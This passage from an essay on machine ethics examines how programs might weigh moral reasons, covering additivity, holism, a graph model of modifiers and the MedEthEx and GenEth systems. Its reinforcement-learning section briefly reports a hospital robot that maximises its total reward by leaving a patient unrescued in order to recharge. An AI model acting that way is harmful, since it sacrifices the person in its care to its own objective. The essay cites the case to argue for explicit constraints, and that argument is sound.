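The overall measure is therefore a weighted sum of the separate ones. The proof comes from economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the welfare of individuals. By the third assumption, the overall measure depends only on the separate scores. If a coin toss decides between two options, the gamble's score on each value is halfway between the two options' scores, and its overall score must be halfway between their overall scores. A rule that always turns halfway scores into halfway totals has to multiply each score by a fixed weight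 and add the results. The fourth assumption makes the weights positive.

Wedgwood prefers to count reasons against options. For each value, the best option has no reason against it, and every other option has a reason against it whose strength depends on how far it falls short. Suppose the cheaper restaurant is 1 point worse on food and the more expensive one is 5 points worse on price. With a weight of 2 for food and 1 for price, the total is 2 against the cheaper restaurant and 5 against the more expensive one, so you should choose the cheaper one. The calculation uses only differences, so an interval scale is enough.

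The argument for adding strengths depends mostly on the assumptions about gambles. Suppose one action scores 10 for honesty and 0 for fairness, and another scores 0 for honesty and 10 for fairness. A coin toss between them scores 5 for each value on average, so by the third assumption it is as good as an action that is certain to score 5 for each. Someone who thinks a decent action needs some honesty and some fairness will prefer the certain action, and so will have to reject at least one assumption. Wedgwood allows for caution about a single value, since further amounts of it may add less and less strength, but this doesn't resolve the conflict because the scores already measure strength.

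The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Wedgwood thinks they express a judgement about how much each value matters, and he doesn't decide whether there is one correct weighting or a range of permissible ones. He allows that the weights may vary with the options available and the values at stake. If they do, a programmer can't assume that the weights from one case apply to the next.

### Heat, rain and other awkward pairs

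It is widely accepted that the strengths of reasons don't always add up. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but rain can make the heat more bearable, so the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* also gives an example in which the reasons overlap. The fact that shooting someone would cause pain is a reason not to shoot, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but their combined strength is not the sum of their separate strengths.

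Chris Tucker, who wrote the entry, defends a narrower claim called Restricted Addition. It covers only reasons that don't overlap and are fundamental, meaning they don't derive from other reasons. It also holds fixed any background facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. The options must be specific enough that no further detail would affect whether they are permissible. Heat and rain are not a counterexample, because they count against running only by making it unpleasant. The program should represent them as one reason, the unpleasantness of the run.

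Wedgwood also explains why heat and rain look like separate reasons. Suppose a run's unpleasantness is 8 in dry heat, 6 in cool rain and 3 in warm rain, and that heat and rain seldom occur together. If you hear only that it is hot, there is perhaps a 90 per cent chance that it is dry, so the expected unpleasantness is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. If you hear only that it is raining, the same method gives 5.7. If you hear both, it is 3. Both facts are evidence of how unpleasant the run would be, so they don't have separate strengths to add.

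This is a good answer in theory, but the programmer then needs to know which reasons are fundamental, and philosophers have no agreed list. Another option is to score heat and rain separately and add a correction when they occur together. If heat scores −8, rain scores −6 and the correction is +11, the total for a hot, rainy day is −3. Corrections like this can fit any pattern, but each combination of factors may need its own number, and ten factors have 1,023 combinations, counting the single factors.

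### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that adding fails even for reasons that do not interfere with each other. He compares two kinds of case:

- **Either reason is enough.** You promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people when you could afford it, and giving is also kind. You ought to give if at least one of these reasons applies.
- **Both reasons are needed.** A court asks you to confirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state. You ought to confirm it only if it is true and the state is legitimate, so that confirming is both honest and just.

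In Keeling's version of the additive model, a factor counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplied by its weight. With weights *a* and *b*, the total is *a* − *b* when only the first factor is present and *b* − *a* when only the second is, so the two totals are opposites. If either factor alone is enough, both totals must pass the threshold for acting, which is possible only if both are zero and zero passes. If both factors are needed, both totals must fail, which is possible only if both are zero and zero fails. The program therefore can't handle both kinds of case with the same threshold.

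Keeling considers and rejects several repairs. A threshold that changes from case to case needs an explanation of what changes it. Replacing exact weights with ranges brings back the same dilemma. Counting an absent factor as zero instead of −1 lets a program handle cases where either reason is enough, but a single reason in favour is then always enough, so the program can't handle cases where both are needed. Adding a constant to the total would work, but the constant would have to be positive in some cases and negative in others. Keeling also objects that the constant matches nothing we notice when we deliberate.

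An example from Nair makes Keeling's constant look less mysterious. Suppose a film worth $15 to you and a meal worth $20 are both across a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither alone is worth the toll, but together they are worth $35, so you should cross. If the toll were $10, either alone would be worth crossing for. The toll has the same effect as Keeling's constant, and it is an ordinary reason against crossing.

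Keeling would say that his examples have no toll, because he stipulates that any background reasons balance out. But if something favours an act and nothing on balance counts against it, it's hard to see why that wouldn't be enough to justify the act. In the court case, something does count against confirming when either factor is missing, since you would be lying or helping an unjust state. Suppose honesty and justice count 5 each in favour, while dishonesty and injustice count 10 each against. The total is 10 if confirming is both honest and just, and −5 if it is only one of them, which is the right result. Keeling's dilemma is a good objection to treating the absence of a reason as an equally strong reason on the other side, but a much weaker objection to adding strengths.

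### Measuring a reason by what it changes

In *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, Sher (2018) models how the weights of related reasons combine. Schwarz explains the guiding idea in *Sher on the weight of reasons*: a reason's weight is measured by how much the act's desirability would change if one learned that reason. The treatment example shows how this avoids counting anything twice. Suppose the treatment is equally likely to add no years, one year or two years to the patient's life.

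| What the patient learns | Expected extra years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | None |
| At least one year | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| At least two years | 2 | +1 |
| Both facts | 2 | +1 |

Adding the separate changes would give 1.5, which is too high. But the changes add up correctly if the patient learns the facts in sequence. "At least one year" contributes 0.5, and "at least two years" then contributes another 0.5, for a total of 1. Adding in sequence always works on this measure because each step starts where the last one ended.

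The drawback is that a reason no longer has a fixed strength. Suppose the film and the meal are at the same time, so you can have only one, and you had expected to find nothing across the bridge. Learning about the film first makes crossing worth $15 more, and learning about the meal then adds $5. In the other order, the meal adds $20 and the film adds nothing. The total is $20 either way, which is less than the toll, but the film has no fixed share of it.

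Nair takes a similar approach with probabilities, using work on how pieces of evidence combine to support a hypothesis. This fits Kearns and Star's definition of a reason to act as evidence that one ought to act. Probabilities of 90 and 60 per cent can't be added, so Nair instead divides the probability of finding the evidence if one ought to act by the probability of finding it if one ought not to, and takes the logarithm of the result.

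With logarithms to base 2, a fact that is four times as probable if one ought to act as if one ought not to has a strength of 2, and a fact that is twice as probable has a strength of 1. Together they are eight times as probable, which gives a strength of 3, provided the two facts are independent both when one ought to act and when one ought not to. If the second fact only repeats the first, the combined strength stays at 2.

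In Nair's example of reasons that aren't independent, John and Bill avoid each other. Hearing that John will be at a party is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will come, and so is hearing that Bill will be there. Together, the two reports show that this belief is false. The reports aren't independent, because if exactly one of the men is coming and John is, the chance that Bill is coming is zero. The same measure therefore covers both reasons that add up and reasons that don't, as long as the program has the joint probabilities.

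It gives odd results as a measure of moral strength. If two jars of coffee are otherwise identical, learning that one is a penny cheaper makes it almost certain that you ought to buy it. On this measure, the penny could be a stronger reason than a stranger's illness, which leaves some doubt about whether you ought to stop. Sher's measure avoids this result because a penny hardly changes how desirable the purchase is.

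Nair also points out that the approach suits philosophers who define reasons in terms of something else, such as evidence. Those who think reasons are basic can use Sher's model for reasons to act, but they must assume that numbers can represent strengths.

### Strength to require and strength to justify

Suppose you could save a child from a burning building, but only by suffering severe burns. Most people think you are permitted to stay outside and that going in would be admirable. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, meaning that it is better than something else you are permitted to do.

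If each reason has one number, this verdict is very hard to get. Going in is wrong if avoiding the burns is the stronger reason, and staying outside is wrong if saving the child is. Both options are permissible only if the strengths are exactly equal, and then a small dog in the child's arms would break the tie and make the rescue compulsory. On Ruth Chang's view, the reasons could be on a par, and the dog would then make no difference, but parity doesn't explain how going in can be better. Tucker argues in *Parity, moral options, and the weights of reasons* that parity solves only one of two paradoxes that arise from giving each reason a single weight.

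The philosopher Joshua Gert gives each reason two strengths. Its justifying strength is how well it makes an act permissible, and its requiring strength is how well it makes the alternatives impermissible. An act is permissible if the requiring strength for each alternative does not exceed the justifying strength for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with numbers for the fire:

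| Reason | Justifying strength | Requiring strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding severe burns | 500 | 5 |
| Saving the child | 100 | 100 |

Staying outside is permissible because 500 exceeds 100. Going in is permissible because 100 exceeds 5. Daniel Muñoz adds a rule that the better option is the one with the greater requiring strength. Going in is better by this rule, at 100 to 5, and it goes beyond duty because staying outside is also permissible. The dog would raise the 100 slightly and change nothing else.

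The usual image of a pair of scales does not allow the proportion of justifying to requiring strength to differ between reasons. Tucker (2021) explains in *Weighing Reasons Against* that, on a single pair of scales, a reason can push an act towards being permissible only to the extent that it pushes the alternative towards being impermissible. Tucker's own account uses two pairs of scales. One compares the justifying strength for an act with the requiring strength for its alternative to determine whether the act is permissible. The other does the same for the alternative. Reasons on the same pan can still add up, so someone can accept two kinds of strength and keep addition.

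The distinction matters for Victor too. If his fee's strength is a single number, a large enough fee outweighs the client's right to know and makes it wrong to tell her the truth, which is absurd. If the fee has high justifying strength but almost no requiring strength, it might permit silence but could hardly make honesty wrong. Someone who thinks a fee can't even excuse silence can lower its justifying strength as well.

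A case by Frances Kamm adds a complication. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see the burning building. You can go to the café, go in and save the child but suffer the burns, or stand and watch. Watching seems wrong, although it would be permissible if you had made no promise. The explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that avoiding the burns is a reason to watch instead of going in, but not a reason to watch instead of going to the café, since you would avoid the burns there too.

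We can check this with two strengths. Let the promise have 25 of each, and add strengths where reasons combine.

| Option | Compared with | Justifying strength for the option | Requiring strength for the alternative | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Save the child | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Watch | Keep the promise | 0 | 25 | No |
| Save the child | Watch | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Save the child | Keep the promise | 100 | 5 + 25 = 30 | Yes |
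| Keep the promise | Save the child | 500 + 25 = 525 | 100 | Yes |
| Keep the promise | Watch | 25 | 0 | Yes |

You may save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand and watch. To get this result, the program has to work out the reasons separately for each pair of options, rather than give each option a single total.

In *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, Streit (2024) develops a formal version in a defeasible logic, which, like default logic, allows for exceptions. A reason can require an act or merely justify it, and Streit shows that this distinction resolves many of the paradoxes about going beyond duty. This suggests that the distinction doesn't depend on numbers such as 500 and 5, which would be hard to defend.

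Some philosophers reject the distinction. Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that it is "not in good standing" and that attempts to explain it through two parallel definitions fail. Sergio Tenenbaum worries that it would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Wedgwood explains going beyond duty without it, but his account also needs more than one number for each reason. He suggests that several weightings of self-interest and morality are permissible, and that saintly people give morality an unusually high weight. A program could store several weightings, as with Sartre's student, and allow any option that comes out best under at least one of them. It would need a separate moral ranking to record that saving the child is better.

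### A single reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, called a reward, for what it does in a given situation, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Knoks and Slavkovik ask what this number could mean in terms of reasons. A positive reward might be a reason for an action, and a negative one a reason against it. But there are usually several different kinds of reasons for and against the same action. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but bad for your health, and one number can't show both. Adding a separate reward for morality doesn't solve the problem, because it still leaves room for only one kind of moral reason.

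The reward may be a sum of the strengths of the reasons for and against an act, and if strengths do add up, the program's verdicts can be correct. For example, if keeping a promise adds 10 and the harm it causes subtracts 7, the program receives 3 and keeps the promise, as it should. But it can't distinguish this case from one where a minor benefit adds 3 and nothing counts against it. It therefore has no record of the people it harmed and may owe something to, and it can't explain its choice by citing the reasons on each side.

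If reasons have two strengths, a program that maximises one reward can also give wrong verdicts. It will treat both staying outside the burning building and going in as acceptable only if their expected rewards are exactly equal.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes another problem with relying on a single total. A hospital robot can resuscitate a patient now, but doing so will leave its battery too low to reach the charging station. Other patients will probably need resuscitating later. If the expected number of later rescues is high enough, the robot maximises its total by leaving the patient to recharge. Raising the reward for a rescue doesn't help, because it makes the later rescues more valuable too. Baum and colleagues think the robot ought to save the patient in front of it, or at least that people would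 not trust a robot that left. They propose explicit moral principles that rule out some choices before the robot maximises its total. A utilitarian might defend recharging, so the example shows a conflict with common moral views more than a mistake in the arithmetic.

Knoks and Slavkovik are more hopeful about work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose programs receive a separate reward for each of several values. These rewards can stand for different kinds of moral reason. But the programs rank the values by lexical priority, in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik object that saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

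## What if the strength of a reason changes with the circumstances?

The simplest program for weighing reasons has a fixed table of strengths. It looks up the strength of each reason in a new case, compares them and gives a verdict. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that no such table can be right, because the same fact may be a strong reason in one case and no reason at all in another.

### Dancy's examples

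Dancy's view is called holism about reasons. It holds that a fact's strength as a reason, or even the side it favours, can change from case to case. Atomism denies this, so that a fact that is a reason in one case is an equally strong reason, on the same side, in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most ethical theorists seem to have assumed atomism until the end of the twentieth century, but holism may now have the upper hand. The encyclopedia and a seminar handout, Harvard University's *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), collect Dancy's examples, including these:

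| Fact | Usual effect | Circumstance | Effect then |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to do something | Reason to do it | Someone forced you to promise | No reason |
| You borrowed a book from someone | Reason to return it to them | They had stolen it from a library | No reason to return it to them |
| Somebody needs help | Reason to help | You are the only person around | Stronger reason to help |
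| Somebody needs help | Reason to help | The trouble is their own fault | Weaker reason to help |
| Somebody would enjoy something | Reason to help them do it | They would enjoy humiliating people | Reason not to help |

Some of these examples are easier to resist than others. A fixed table can represent the utilitarian reply that a bully's enjoyment still counts in favour of helping him, but that his victims' suffering outweighs it.

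A forced promise is a harder case. Suppose a table gives every promise a strength of 2, and a mugger lets you go once you promise to bring him fifty dollars tomorrow. The program counts a reason of strength 2 in favour of bringing the money. Lowering the strength of all promises would help here, but it would also make the program break ordinary promises too easily.

Dancy also argues from reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is not red. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should work differently from all other reasons. The Harvard University handout points out that many philosophers would reject the example, since they don't think appearances are basic reasons for belief.

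### Describing the reason more fully

An atomist can reply that the table only needs to describe each reason more fully. The reason to keep a promise is that you freely promised, and the reason to return a book is that you borrowed it from its rightful owner. Neither reason is present in Dancy's cases, so neither has changed in strength. Crisp similarly objects in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007) that Dancy's examples are not about ultimate reasons. The fact that an action makes an animal suffer, for instance, seems to count against it in every case.

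Dancy answers that the description will keep growing. The promise must be freely made, but perhaps it must also not rest on a lie, and the other person must not have released you from it. The description may eventually include so much of the case that it is useless to anyone who has to decide. According to the handout, this is doubtful because it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's examples. Dancy also says that nothing guarantees the description will stop growing, but that would show only that reasons need not have fixed strengths. Some reasons might still have them.

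The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports another worry, that if reasons are such large bundles of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice. If four circumstances affect how much a promise counts, and each can be present or absent, a program using the atomist's table needs a strength for each of 16 fully described kinds of promise. A program that stores one strength for promises and one adjustment for each circumstance needs only five numbers.

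The atomist's table has the advantage of being able to represent any pattern, such as two circumstances that each weaken a promise slightly but together cancel it. With five numbers, the program can represent only the patterns that its rule for combining adjustments allows.

### Default and final weights

In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) accepts holism but still compares reasons by weighing them on a scale. For Tucker, a fact has a default weight, which is the same in every case, and a final weight (or "embedded weight", in Tucker's terms), which depends on the circumstances. If the two differ, some particular fact must explain why. That fact may be an undercutter, which cancels the reason, an attenuator, which weakens it, or an amplifier, which strengthens it. None of these is itself a reason for or against the action. In Dancy's examples, the mugger's threat is an undercutter,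 and your being the only person around is an amplifier.

Truth-Teller's qualifiers also raised or lowered a reason's strength, but the program had no default weight for them to change.

Dancy thinks that scales are the wrong image for a holist, since a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan. Tucker replies that physical weight depends on circumstances too. Objects weigh less in space than on Earth, and slightly less when the Moon is overhead. But once the relevant circumstances are fixed, so is the weight. A program can therefore work out the final weights first and then compare only those.

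Many holists have given up Dancy's earliest examples, and Tucker relies instead on our special concern for the people close to us. Suppose a man can save either his wife or two strangers, and each life has a default weight of 10. He seems to have twice as much reason to save the strangers, yet most people think he may save his wife. One explanation is that the marriage is a further reason, with a weight of at least 10. Tucker prefers to treat the marriage as an amplifier that raises the weight of her life to at least 20. If the marriage were a separate reason, he argues, the man would have two aims, to save his wife and to save his marriage, and would have to admit that if he had been acting for her sake alone, he should have saved the strangers.

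The husband does seem strange, but the example doesn't settle the dispute, because an atomist can say that "my wife will die" and "a stranger will die" are different reasons with different fixed strengths. A programmer may care less about which account is right than about how many numbers each one requires.

### Reasons in a graph

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) model default and final weights formally in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They represent a case as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each reason has an arrow to the option it supports or opposes. Each undercutter, attenuator or amplifier has an arrow to the reason it affects or to another such fact, since a fact can also cancel an undercutter or weaken an amplifier. Everything except the options has a default weight of zero or more.

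The graph must be finite and have no cycles, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The program begins with the points that nothing else affects, whose final weights equal their default weights. It then follows the arrows until it reaches the reasons. If two amplifiers affected each other, the program would need each one's final weight before it could calculate the other's.

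Alcaraz and colleagues offer four functions for calculating final weights. In the table below, *w* is the default weight of a reason. The final weights of its amplifiers are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, which sum to *P*, and those of its attenuators are *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, which sum to *M*. The factor *u* is 0 if any undercutter of the reason has a final weight above zero, and 1 otherwise.

| Function | Final weight |
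|---|---|
| Additive | *u* × max(0, *w* + *P* − *M*) |
| Multiplicative | *u* × *w* × [(1 + *p*₁)(1 + *p*₂)…] ÷ [(1 + *m*₁)(1 + *m*₂)…] |
| First mixed | *u* × *w* × (1 + *P*) ÷ (1 + *M*) |
| Second mixed | *u* × *w* × (1 + *P* − *M*) if *P* is at least *M*; otherwise *u* × *w* ÷ (1 + *M* − *P*) |

In words, they work as follows:

- **Additive:** Add the amplifiers to the default weight and subtract the attenuators. If the result is below zero, use zero.
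- **Multiplicative:** Multiply or divide once for each modifier. An amplifier of 2 triples the weight, and an attenuator of 2 divides it by three.
- **First mixed:** Add up the amplifiers and multiply once, then add up the attenuators and divide once.
- **Second mixed:** Set the amplifiers against the attenuators, then multiply or divide by one plus the difference.

The additive function needs its floor at zero because a strong enough attenuator would otherwise turn a reason against an action into a reason for it.

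The program then adds up the final weights of the reasons for each option and subtracts those of the reasons against it. (This assumes that strengths can be summed, which some philosophers dispute.) The options with the highest total are permissible. If only one option has the highest total, it is required and the others are forbidden.

### Who gets the cake?

Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate the model with an example. Your mother gave you a piece of cake yesterday and made you promise to eat it. You are now on a video call with her, with the cake in front of you and your hungry niece beside you. You and your niece would both enjoy the cake. But your niece stole a toy from another child earlier today, and it would be unfair to reward her. You can eat the cake or give it to your niece.

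At first, nothing modifies the reasons, so their default weights are also their final weights. Eating scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so eating the cake is required.

Then your mother notices the hungry look and releases you from your promise, which undercuts the promise. You also learn that your niece sincerely regrets the theft. Her regret is an attenuator with a weight of 2, so it lowers the theft's weight from 3 to 1.

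| Reason | Side | Default weight | Final weight after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | For eating | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | For eating | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | For giving | 3 | 3 |
| Your niece would enjoy it | For giving | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece stole a toy | Against giving | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for eating** | | **4** | **2** |
| **Total for giving** | | **2** | **4** |

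The score is now 2 for eating the cake and 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 for giving it to her, so you must give it to her. With a fixed table, you would still have to eat it.

All four functions give the same results here. Each reduces the promise's strength to zero because the release has a positive weight. For the theft, the additive function gives 3 − 2 = 1. The other three give 3 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1, because there is only one attenuator and no amplifier.

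This verdict requires both changes. If your mother releases you from the promise but your niece has no regrets, each option scores 2. If your niece is sorry but the promise stands, each option scores 4. You may choose either option in both cases because the scores are tied.

The model can also represent a fact that cancels an undercutter. Suppose your mother was actually talking to somebody else when she seemed to release you. This fact undercuts the release, so the promise regains its weight of 2. The niece is still sorry, so the scores are now 4 each.

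### Where the four functions disagree

Now suppose the niece stole another child's savings, a worse act with a default weight of 6. Everything else stays as it was after the two changes.

| Function | Final weight of the theft | Eating | Giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | Eat the cake |
| The other three | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | Give it to her |

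The choice of function is partly a moral one, because it determines whether regret removes a fixed amount of a wrong's weight or a fixed share of it. Neither seems right for every wrong. The additive function always removes 2, which completely cancels a theft with a weight of 1 but makes little difference to one with a weight of 60. The other functions always remove two-thirds, so the minor theft still counts a little, but the serious one falls from 60 to 20.

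The multiplicative and mixed functions can also differ from one another, but only when a reason has more than one modifier. These are the final weights of a reason with a default weight of 3:

| Modifiers | Additive | Multiplicative | First mixed | Second mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two amplifiers of 2 | 7 | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Two attenuators of 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An amplifier of 3 and an attenuator of 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

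The choice of function also affects what an amplifier does. Under the additive function, an amplifier of 10 on the wife's life has the same effect as a separate reason of 10 to save her, unless something undercuts the original reason, so Tucker's distinction between amplifiers and separate reasons makes almost no difference to the verdict. Under the other functions, an amplifier of 1 doubles the weight of her life, whatever that weight is.

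In all four functions, an undercutter with any positive weight cancels a reason completely, which has odd results. Suppose your mother grudgingly releases you from your promise. The release has a default weight of 3, and her reluctance is an attenuator of 3 on it. The additive function reduces the release to zero, so the promise returns at full strength. The other three reduce it to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, which still cancels the promise completely. A half-hearted release cannot merely weaken the promise in any of the functions, unless the programmer enters the release as an attenuator from the start.

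Alcaraz and colleagues concede that each function may seem arbitrary on its own, but their experiments with randomly generated cases suggest that the choice of function matters less than one might think. This is reassuring about a program's average accuracy, but it doesn't settle what to do in the cake example.

### What the graph leaves out

None of the four functions turns a reason for an action into a reason against it, or the reverse. To represent the bully's enjoyment as Dancy sees it, a programmer has to enter it twice, once as a reason for helping him and once as a reason against. The fact that he enjoys humiliating people undercuts the reason for helping. In ordinary cases, the harmlessness of the fun undercuts the reason against. This gives the right results, but the program contains two reasons with separate weights, while Dancy sees a single fact that can count for or against helping.

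How often this is necessary depends on how many facts count for an act in some circumstances and against it in others. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (2002), Cullity defends the middle view that some facts switch in this way and others never do. He is a holist, but he denies that the bully's enjoyment is an example of such a switch.

The model also has no enablers, which are facts that turn something into a reason when it is not one by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that sentience may be an enabler, which would explain why we have reason to benefit beavers but not bacteria. An amplifier can act as an enabler under the additive function, because it can raise a default weight of zero, but under the other functions the weight stays at zero however strong the amplifier is. The programmer can instead give every benefit a positive default weight and enter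 the lack of sentience as an undercutter.

A model that bans cycles can still include facts that weaken each other. In one of Tucker's examples, benefiting Bert or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, but benefiting both has a weight of only 18. Tucker's explanation is that each benefit attenuates the other to 9. The programmer can avoid a cycle of arrows by entering each benefit twice, once as a reason and once as an attenuator of the other reason. But if Bert turns out not to want his benefit, the programmer has to cancel both of its entries.

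The strength of a reason may also depend on the alternative, as in Kamm's case of the burning building and the café. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a reason separate weights for each pair of options. The paper makes it optional to assume that a reason has the same weight in every comparison. The graph model instead gives each reason one final weight for the whole case.

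### Finding the weights and the modifiers

Someone also has to supply the default weights. The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that we can observe only how much a reason counts in a particular case, and that a holist could explain away any awkward verdict by inventing a suitable modifier. Tucker replies that we can work back from verdicts to weights, as physicists infer the behaviour of electrons they can't see. A modifier invented for one case must also give plausible results in the others where it occurs.

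The cake example shows how easily this can go wrong with too few cases. The two original verdicts were that you must eat the cake at first, and that you must give it away once your mother has released you and your niece is sorry. Suppose the theft has a default weight of 2 and regret makes no difference to it. Eating then wins by 4 to 3 at first, and giving wins by 3 to 2 after your mother releases you. Both verdicts are the same as before, so we can't use them to work out whether regret matters. We need a third case, in which your mother releases you but your niece isn't sorry. With the original weights you may do either, but with the new ones you must give her the cake.

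Even this test works only if somebody has thought of regret as a possible modifier. Alcaraz and colleagues leave the structure of the graph to experts, such as professional ethicists, who would have to list the relevant reasons and everything that can modify them.

Dancy's more radical view, particularism, implies that the experts could never finish. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes the particularist claim that no finite statement can capture when a fact gives us a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists regard moral principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. A program that relies on the graph does not have this sensitivity.

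The graph solves the problem that holism poses for a fixed table. With the right entries, it can represent every example in Dancy's list, including the one where a fact switches between counting for an action and counting against it. It does not resolve the particularist objection, because using a finite graph means assuming that the list of modifiers is finite.

However, particularism does not follow from holism, because a reason's strength can vary according to a rule. On one reading, for example, Kant counts a person's happiness in favour of an action only if pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. Tucker adds that it would make little sense to speak of a reason's weight if endlessly many circumstances could change it. It is also hard to name more than three or four conditions for Dancy's own examples, which suggests that the lists of conditions may be manageable, at least for a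 program that handles a narrow range of cases.

An incomplete list is still a serious risk, because the program treats a missing modifier as one that makes no difference. If the expert forgot that people can release each other from promises, the program would score each reason at 4 in the final version of the cake case and let you eat the cake. If the expert had also forgotten about regret, the program would output that you must eat the cake, just as the fixed table does, with no sign that anything was missing.

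## Can a program learn the strengths from cases that people have judged?

People often find it easier to judge a case than to give its reasons numerical weights. A doctor may be sure that she should try again to persuade a patient without knowing what weight to give the patient's autonomy. Several programs therefore start from people's verdicts, look for a rule or a set of weights that reproduces them, and apply it to new cases.

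### A medical rule from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, first worked on a utilitarian program called Jeremy. It scored each person's pleasure from −2 to 2, multiplied the score by its likelihood and added up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five. They preferred a list of duties like Ross's but needed a way to settle conflicts between duties.

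The program MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions from −2 to 2 on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. Accepting scores 2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous, and 1 if it is not, for example because the patient is misinformed or irrationally afraid. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy.

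In one case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, fairly free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. Trying again to persuade him scores 1 on harm, 1 on quality of life and −1 on autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and 1. Trying again is therefore 2 points better on both harm and quality of life, and 2 points worse on autonomy. The ethicist says to try again.

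The program learned from this case and three others. The numbers measure how much better or worse trying again is than accepting.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Quality of life | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| Medication that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
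| Chemotherapy, because he thinks he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The positive examples are the four cases, and the negative examples are the same cases with the two actions swapped. The rule has several clauses, each setting a minimum for every difference. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The clause that covers the cancer case requires an action to be at least 1 point better on harm and at most 2 points worse on autonomy, whatever the difference in quality of life.

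The complete rule has four clauses. Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. The scoring allows only 18 different cases, and the rule learned from four of them also covers the other 14.

The Andersons chose this method partly because they thought fixed weights could not represent the verdicts, and on their scores this is correct. In the antibiotic case, 3 times the weight of autonomy has to exceed 4 times the combined weight of harm and quality of life, so autonomy must weigh more than those two together. In the cancer case, 2 times the weight of autonomy has to be less than 2 times that combined weight, so autonomy must weigh less than the two together. No weights of zero or more satisfy both conditions.

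But the problem comes from the scores. The verdicts imply that the step from a partly autonomous refusal to a fully autonomous one is very large, while the original scale makes it only one point. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 8 instead of 2, weights of 4 for harm, 2 for quality of life and 3 for autonomy give the right verdict in all 18 cases. As with Alexy's weight formula, the result depends on which numbers stand for the grades.

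### GenEth and its test

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that applies this method to any kind of dilemma. The ethicist doesn't have to list the duties in advance. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the description is missing something. The ethicist can resolve the contradiction by adding a feature or widening the range of scores.

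One example used with GenEth is a car that can take control from its driver. The program starts with a rule that makes every action preferable to every other, then raises the rule's minimums until it excludes the wrong verdicts. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. Taking over and not interfering differ only in how far they respect the driver's autonomy, so the program raises the minimum for autonomy. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The first clause can't cover this case because taking over is worse for autonomy, so the program adds a second clause, under which an action is preferable if it does better at staying in the lane.

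After six cases, the rule makes an action preferable to the alternative if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It does better at staying in the lane.
- It does better at preventing a collision.
- It does better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit and is at most 1 point worse at preventing imminent harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of staying in the lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

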